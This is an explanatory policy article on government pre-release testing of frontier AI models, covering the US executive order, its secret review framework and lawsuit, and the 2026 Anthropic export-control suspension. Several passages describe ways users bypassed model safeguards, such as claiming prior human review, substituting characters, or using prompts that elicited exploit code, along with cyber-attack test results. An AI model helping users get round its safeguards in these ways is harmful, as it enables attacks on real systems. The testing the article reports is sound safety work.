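# Government review of AI models before release: can it be transparent, fair and fast?

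## What is a government review of an AI model release?

In a government review of an AI model release, a public body, or another organization acting on its behalf, examines a model before the developer offers it to the public. Such reviews cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department.

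The word "review" covers very different arrangements. In some, a developer gives government scientists access to a model, hears what they found and releases it whenever it likes. In others, releasing the model without permission would break the law.

### The stages of a review

Most reviews run through the same stages, and an imaginary model, Heron, can go through them here.

A review begins with a trigger, the rule that decides which models the government examines. Some triggers are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating frontier AI much as the United States regulates aircraft, would require any model that a company plans to train above some large compute threshold to enter the process before training starts. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and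 Heron's developer planned to use three times that, the developer would know well in advance that Heron was covered. Other triggers are based on what a model can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, bases its trigger on advanced cyber capabilities. Capability is closer to what worries governments, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, so Heron's developer might not find out until late that Heron was covered.

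The developer then submits the model for testing. Reviewers need more than the version customers will get, because a commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers who see only refusals learn little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

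In one example of the testing stage, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, in April 2026 and published the scores in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network where a full takeover takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary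 IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

Testers can also attack a model's safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes earlier work in which CAISI and Anthropic found that a user could bypass safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses.

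Suppose Heron gets the same scores as Mythos Preview. The reviewer then has to make a determination, which is the decision about the release, and a score of "3 out of 10" isn't enough to settle it. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would beat well-defended ones. One official might hold Heron back on those grounds, while another might tell companies to install their security updates, which is roughly what UK AISI advised. To choose between these responses, a reviewer needs a standard for how much capability is too much, and in whose hands.

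The last stage is the consequence for Heron. Its developer may be allowed to release it as planned, or may first have to repair a safeguard. The developer may instead have to limit it for a while to trusted partners, organisations that get a model before the general public and can use it to fix their own systems. In the harshest case, the developer cannot release it at all. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a model that meets its requirements gets a "deployment card", which sets the legal conditions for its use and the safety measures that must continue after release. If Heron is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, its release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

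### Who can stop a release

Under voluntary testing, only the developer can stop a release, and it may launch the model the day after receiving the testers' findings. Britain set up its institute on these terms. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* quotes the UK government's 2023 statement that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". A bad result may still embarrass a developer into waiting, but only if the developer agrees to testing in the first place. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in the voluntary US scheme if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review is too short to find the risks.

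Under a notification rule with a waiting period, the developer must report Heron to the government and then wait for a fixed time before releasing it. The government can stop the release during that time. If it doesn't, Heron launches, even if the reviewer had too few staff to finish the review. American drug law once had a similar deadline. *Certified Safe* recounts that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. Amendments in 1962 raised this to 180 days and let the agency require clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

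Under an approval system, release is unlawful by default, and the regulator permits it only on the basis of experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The company can't release Heron while the regulator is undecided. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft this way, and the FDA now does the same for drugs. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the company would also need authorisation to begin training.

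A government may also have powers outside its review scheme. The US scheme was voluntary, but in June 2026 the administration used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. China and the European Union have binding rules for AI models.

### The two errors

A reviewer can delay or block a model that would have done no serious harm. A reviewer can also pass a dangerous one.

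*Certified Safe* opens with a 1937 case in which the S.E. Massengill Company's control lab cleared a liquid form of the strep drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company shipped 633 crates, and nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until patients began to die. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The lab belonged to the manufacturer, but a government reviewer whose tests measured the wrong property would fail in the same way.

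AI testers can miss a danger through bad luck too. Suppose each of Heron's attempts to take over the simulated network has an independent one in twenty chance of success. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so testers who make ten attempts will probably miss the danger. But an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can reduce the risk of missing a danger by running more attempts and giving the model more computing power in each. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. But longer testing also means a longer delay, which is the other kind of error if the model is safe.

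That error also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Maintainers have since fixed both. If a reviewer had kept the model from everyone, including defenders, the flaws might still be there for someone else to find. Technology companies also worry that the United States could slow itself down in its competition with China if Washington goes too far, according to *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* (Ticong, 2026).

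How cautious a reviewer should be depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to delay a safe model. An official who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless delay should hold a model back whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. If the official thinks it is only 9 times as bad, the cut-off is 10%. The harm from each error is hard to estimate, and people who disagree about review often disagree more about these harms than about any particular model.

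### What "transparency" can mean

People who ask for a transparent review may want different things. Some may want public rules on which models the government reviews, how long a review can take, who decides and on what grounds. Heron's developer needs these rules to plan a launch, and so does a start-up with no contacts in government. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary US testing framework it finalised in August.

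A developer may want to know what the tests contain. Knowing what kinds of task the government will set would help Heron's makers look for problems early. But if they had the exact questions, they could train Heron to answer them, which would make its score much less meaningful. Reviewers therefore keep some held-out tests, whose tasks developers never see.

The public may care most about published results, such as UK AISI's account of Mythos Preview, which gives the model's scores and plainly states what the simulations left out. CAISI used to publish reports too, but by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

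A government can offer any one of these without the others. The same story draws a contrast with car safety, where US officials crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. The comparison is only partly useful, because a carmaker that designs for a known crash test will usually build a car that protects people better in that kind of crash, whereas a model trained on known test questions may have learned only the answers.

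### How governments came to test models

Government testing of frontier models dates from the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November 2023, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed testing new models before and after deployment. Their statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), mostly sets out plans and shared ambitions, and it created no power to block a release. The UK government described the agreement in a press release as a move away from leaving responsibility for determining the safety of models "solely with the companies". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

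The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute after President Biden issued an executive order in 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. The agreements set terms for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company.

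In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and told the new centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Testing continued, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not yet been released. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements stayed in place after renegotiation. SecureWorld wrote that every major US frontier lab now took part, though its list leaves out Meta, which had been at Bletchley.

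The centre has since been renamed again, to CAISSI. Its duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost the same as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". According to the Associated Press, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The British institute depends on American companies for many of the models it tests, and for a time the US administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it before release. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had reversed that request.

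### Why cyber capabilities changed US policy

The Trump administration had spent its first year removing demands on AI developers, but it changed course in spring 2026 because models were getting better at hacking faster than testers had expected. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, although it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

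When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives about the model, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

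Review before release is unusually well suited to cyber risk. Banks, hospitals and government offices run much of the same software, so one newly found flaw can expose all of them. If defenders get a model a few weeks before attackers do, they can use that time to patch the flaws it finds. Ticong notes that such models could also be valuable to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which could use them to find weaknesses in government systems before adversaries do.

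It briefly looked as if the US government might require AI models to be approved before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the White House was studying a process in which models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Other people with knowledge of the talks described a process that would give the government an early look at new models but perhaps no power to block their launch. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much closer to the second description. It set up a voluntary framework and stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence.

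## What does the US review consist of, and how much of it is public?

Two documents set out the terms of the US review, and only one is public. Executive Order 14409 covers in a few paragraphs who should test advanced models for hacking ability and what developers can arrange with the government. Officials then wrote a framework to fill in the details. The White House has refused to publish any of it. The framework is seven pages long, according to a government list of withheld records described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Outsiders know about its contents mainly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

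### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, covers model releases. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build a testing process and design a voluntary framework. It requires them to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of NIST.

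Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, this means the Director determines where the threshold lies, but reporters have generally taken it to mean that the Director also decides which models are above it. If the Director only sets the threshold, the score of Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, would determine whether it is covered. If the Director designates models one by one, another model with the same score might be treated differently.

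The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so Heron's developer isn't guaranteed to see the threshold or the reasons for a decision. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order itself doesn't define "covered frontier model". Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, called the order "a step in the right direction" but told PBS that it was too vague about how the government would choose models for scrutiny.

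Under section 3(b), the agencies must design the framework "with AI developers". A developer can use it to ask whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order leaves these protections to the framework. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so if a government employee leaked Heron, its developer would need another law or a contract to sue under.

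Developers can also work with the government to select the trusted partners. The order doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. In the order, the White House also asks officials to help small organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing alone might not prioritise a rural hospital, so the government's role in the selection could affect which organisations get access.

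Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The White House made the same point on social media on the day of the signing: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." Just Security argues that the administration gave up little with the disclaimer, because it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The disclaimer also applies only to section 3, so it does not affect export controls or other powers.

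The Congressional Research Service expects developers that take part to cooperate more closely with federal agencies on security, but also to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and adversarial test results. The order provides no new money, so the agencies must do this work with existing funds.

### Thirty days before what?

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which are selected companies. The public gets the model some time after that.

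The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to partners, but many reports count them back from its public release. Fortune (2026) wrote that the government would vet models for up to a month "before their public release", and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) makes the same mistake. The Congressional Research Service gets it right, as does Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, which adds that public release usually follows the partner phase, so the practical delay can be longer than 30 days.

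The order sets no limit on the partner phase, so how much longer the public waits depends on the partners. If Heron is ready on 1 March and the government uses its full 30 days, the trusted partners get the model on 31 March. If they then need six weeks to find and patch flaws in their systems, the public gets Heron on 12 May, 72 days after it was ready. On the mistaken reading, the public could have it on 31 March, and any head start for the partners would have to fit inside the government's 30 days.

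Section 3 sets no minimum length for the government's phase, so a developer that offered two days of access would be within "up to 30 days". The period is also counted back from a date the developer plans, and nothing in section 3 gives the testers more time if they haven't finished by then.

### How 90 days became 30

The administration had first planned to give the government three times as long. A May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, allowed access for up to 90 days, again before release to other trusted partners. Some in the industry had reportedly asked for just 14 days.

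On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and worried about harming American companies in their competition with China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

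The industry was divided over the order. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had led a last-minute push against it with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting. Gizmodo cites reports that Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that any federal review could slow innovation, and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. It also gives another explanation, that the top chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Some of Trump's allies disagreed with Sacks. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to Trump urging him to sign.

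Less than two weeks later, Trump signed the order without a ceremony. Two unnamed officials said senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to an article reposted in the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

The signed order is almost the same as the draft. Alex LaCasse, a writer for the privacy association IAPP, found one significant difference, the cut from 90 days to 30, and a comparison of the two versions of section 3 supports this. The other changes are minor. For example, the signed order adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult, where the draft had named only the head of NIST. The disclaimer about licensing is word for word the same as in the draft. The critics got the 60-day cut, but if Sacks's main worry was that voluntary review would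 become mandatory, the new text did nothing about it.

That reduction left the testers a third of the time, which may have made their job much harder. A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that in earlier testing there had been "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which largely explained their own models to the government. The official said the order was meant to let agencies take a model and test it more thoroughly themselves.

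### What the framework reportedly contains

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with invited companies. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them. Most of the details come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on several unnamed people who knew what officials had said at the meetings.

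OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft of the rules earlier and sent the White House joint comments, according to a Politico report relayed by Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked that developers be free to continue A/B testing, in which a company compares two versions of a product by giving them to different users, without government interference. The White House reportedly agreed. The order told officials to design the framework with developers, so it was reasonable to ask them for comments, but these three companies could influence rules that most of their smaller competitors couldn't read.

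The table separates what is official from what is hearsay.

| Feature of the review | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tests of cyber capabilities, with a threshold for covered models | Official text | White House |
| Government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Official text | White House |
| No oversight of all new models | Named statement, from the White House as an institution | PBS |
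| A seven-page framework dated 31 July 2026 | Official list of withheld records | Bot Mutiny |
| Covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly | Anonymous report | Axios, Nolan |
| Leaves out open models, and does not restrict them once they are out | Anonymous report | Axios |
| Developers should submit versions as close to public release as possible | Anonymous report | Axios |
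| High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access during the review | Anonymous report | Axios |
| Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review | Anonymous report | Axios |
| Developers may continue A/B testing | Anonymous report, relayed from Politico | Campus Technology |

None of the details of the framework's rules comes from a named official. The best-supported detail is that the definitions are vague, because Nolan also had a source familiar with the briefing who said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. Nolan cites Axios or earlier reports for some of the other details, so articles that agree are not always independent confirmation.

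If the reports are right, the framework covers a different set of models than the order does. The order applies to models based on their cyber capabilities, and section 3 doesn't distinguish between closed and open models. The framework's reported definition excludes open models, but "national security risks" could include dangers unrelated to hacking, such as help with biological weapons. Heron might therefore be covered by one and not the other.

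The reported limits on employees are also unclear, because Axios doesn't specify whose employees they apply to. Nolan reads the passage as restricting the developer's own staff. That would be a bigger change than it may seem, because AI companies often use their models internally before releasing them. A developer that had to stop using Heron for 30 days would lose that internal use as well as having to delay the launch. If the limits apply only to government employees who handle the model, they are an ordinary security precaution.

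It's also unclear whether the framework counts the 30 days from the same point as the order. Axios calls them a "pre-release government review period", which could mean release to partners or to the public. Even after the framework was complete, the White House was still finalising what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, Campus Technology reported on 12 August.

### The refusal to publish

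Policymakers had expected to see the framework, because the order makes the benchmarking process secret but not the framework. When Axios asked about this on 3 August, the White House official replied that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that only participating companies would get the details.

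The official's remark explained why the White House thought it was free to keep the framework private, but not why it wanted to. *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that Semafor asked for the reasons and got no response. Although the framework was private, the article's sources said that officials planned a public event later that month to promote it.

Secrecy could weaken a voluntary scheme, since companies that haven't read the rules may not want to join. Semafor found that people in the industry were already worried about this. Axios reported that it was also unclear whether any allied governments could become trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still couldn't tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

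The critics wanted different things from AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, said in a post that Nolan quotes, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, feared that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The text of section 3 doesn't by itself support calling the framework a licensing system, because a developer can decline to take part. The critics need evidence of what happens to companies that decline. Without seeing the framework, though, it is hard to rule out penalties or rewards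 that the order doesn't mention.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They conceded that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions.

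One of their arguments was democratic accountability, since the government would see a powerful technology before anyone else and might be able to deny or restrict the public's access to it. They also argued that Congress needed the framework because it was working on AI laws of its own. Their third argument was that smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage if only the largest companies know the rules. Stan (2026) makes the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that the August preview had largely left out open-source developers.

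The competition argument is strongest for a small company with a closed model that might soon reach the threshold. It might have to prepare for a review without knowing what the review involves, while OpenAI had read the rules in draft. The argument is less clear for open-source developers. Some of the people Nolan cites have noted that these developers may face fewer obstacles than their larger rivals if the framework leaves their models out. Others expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open models told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit those models for review.

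### The lawsuit

By the time of the letter, another group, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, had already sued to obtain the framework. It had requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone obtain federal records unless an exemption applies. The group wanted to know what was in the framework, which companies were taking part and what legal authority lay behind it. It sued on 1 September and asked the same day for a preliminary injunction, an early order before the case is decided. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret'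 Frontier AI Review*.

The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages of records from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. The records did show that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that she expected to agree on a schedule for further records "very soon".

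On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents identifying the trusted partners, records showing the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse, apparently the one the order set up to coordinate work on software flaws. A narrower request usually makes the right records easier for an agency to find, but the agency can still argue that the law lets it withhold them.

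On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to Protect Democracy on behalf of all the defendants. It said that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, that it was withholding every page, and that it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

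The letter came with an index describing each record, and this index is the most informative official document about the framework so far. It lists three kinds of record:

- The framework itself, a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony, which includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch legal advice. This is the only record that the government identified on the question of legal authority.
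- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that could have a covered model before its release.

It lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The messages to companies run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing trusted partners more than five weeks before it finished the framework, which the leaks had not shown. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials clear them, although the index doesn't show how often officials refuse a name or add one.

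### Are the reasons for secrecy convincing?

The government finally gave reasons in the October letter, and they vary by record. For the trusted partners, it relied on exemptions for national security and confidential business information, and on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its case is probably strongest here, because a thief could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to work out where to look for it, and a developer has ordinary commercial reasons not to publish its customers' names. The government could still publish how it chooses partners, or how many there are, without naming them.

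The draft order falls under an exemption that protects legal advice, internal deliberations and communications with the president. Governments commonly keep such drafts private so that advisers can speak candidly, and the public can compare the leaked May text with the signed order anyway. But withholding this record leaves the question of legal authority unanswered. A truly voluntary arrangement needs little authority, but this one needs much more if the critics are right that companies can't realistically refuse.

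The case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The government again cited national security, the 2015 act and the exemption for internal and presidential communications, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But the national security exemption covers only properly classified information. In August the White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that even unclassified things need not go to everyone, which implied that the framework was unclassified. That is hard to reconcile with the government's claim, unless the official was speaking loosely or someone has since classified the framework. Officials had also called the document complete and reviewed it with outside companies, so it no longer looks much like an internal deliberation, though the protection for presidential communications might still apply.

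Some of the seven pages may be sensitive. If they describe the capability threshold, for example, an adversary could learn what worries the NSA most. Knowing which office receives a developer's request, or what happens if a review runs late, seems much less useful to an adversary. The coalition accepted in September that the government could keep some portions secret, so the dispute is over whether any part can be published. A judge can settle that by reading the pages in private and ordering the release of the harmless parts.

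As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and the framework was still secret.

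## What happened when the US government intervened in model releases in 2026?

The US government intervened in two major releases before officials had finished the framework. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models that customers were already using. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of a new model at the administration's request. Developers have released other frontier models since August, but the government's role in those launches is much harder to trace.

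### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme through which companies use Anthropic's strongest models to find flaws in their own software. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable 5's safeguards failed badly enough, ordinary users would have something close to Mythos 5.

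Many of the safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop the model from answering a dangerous request. Anthropic said that in the month before the launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It also set the classifiers to block any request that did not look clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless.

The government had already had a chance to examine these defences. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking them before the launch. None of the testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

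At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

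### An export control on a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Normally, the department controls a product by adding it to a published list that any exporter can check. But the regulations also let its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, notify a company directly without first publishing a general rule. The requirement binds the company once it receives the notice.

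Under US export control law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The order could therefore apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

A licence requirement is formally less strict than a ban, because the government can grant the licence, but the difference meant little to Anthropic on the evening of 12 June. The company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. To keep serving them, it would have needed either a very broad licence or a way to check their nationality.

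The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export-control powers of its kind and noted that a US official had confirmed the directive. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier, but its disclaimer about mandatory licensing doesn't cover export controls.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said on 12 June that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. It later said that researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners, had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said the government issued the directive after learning of the researchers' report.

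Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

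These are the company's own tests, and it had an interest in the result. The argument also assumes that the danger of a bypass depends on what people have been able to do with it so far. An official might care more about what the bypass shows about the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a small gap could be a reason to worry about larger ones. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

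Anthropic says it expected small gaps and designed for them. Since its classifiers block many harmless requests, a bypass can unlock some of those without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes these minor bypasses from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It considers the Amazon technique minor because it "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". This is a good reply if the safeguards around the dangerous abilities are as strong as Anthropic thinks. The thousands of hours of testing support that, though they can't rule out a bypass nobody has found yet.

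The government's public explanation was much less detailed. It cited national security on 12 June. When it withdrew the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods or technology reaching someone who isn't supposed to have them. The wording suggests that the risk had changed since 12 June, but doesn't show how large it had been or how much of a reduction was enough.

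Lutnick also wrote on X that his department and the company had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and gave "alignment across the US Government" as one of the aims, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) took this to mean that Fable 5 had to be aligned with US interests, but the literal wording seems to be about agencies agreeing with one another, which is a different test. The word "approve" is surprising because the administration had just said it wasn't creating a system of approvals.

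Part of the problem was that there was no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials and developers could still disagree about how much weight to give each score, but they would be using the same criteria.

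### How the models came back

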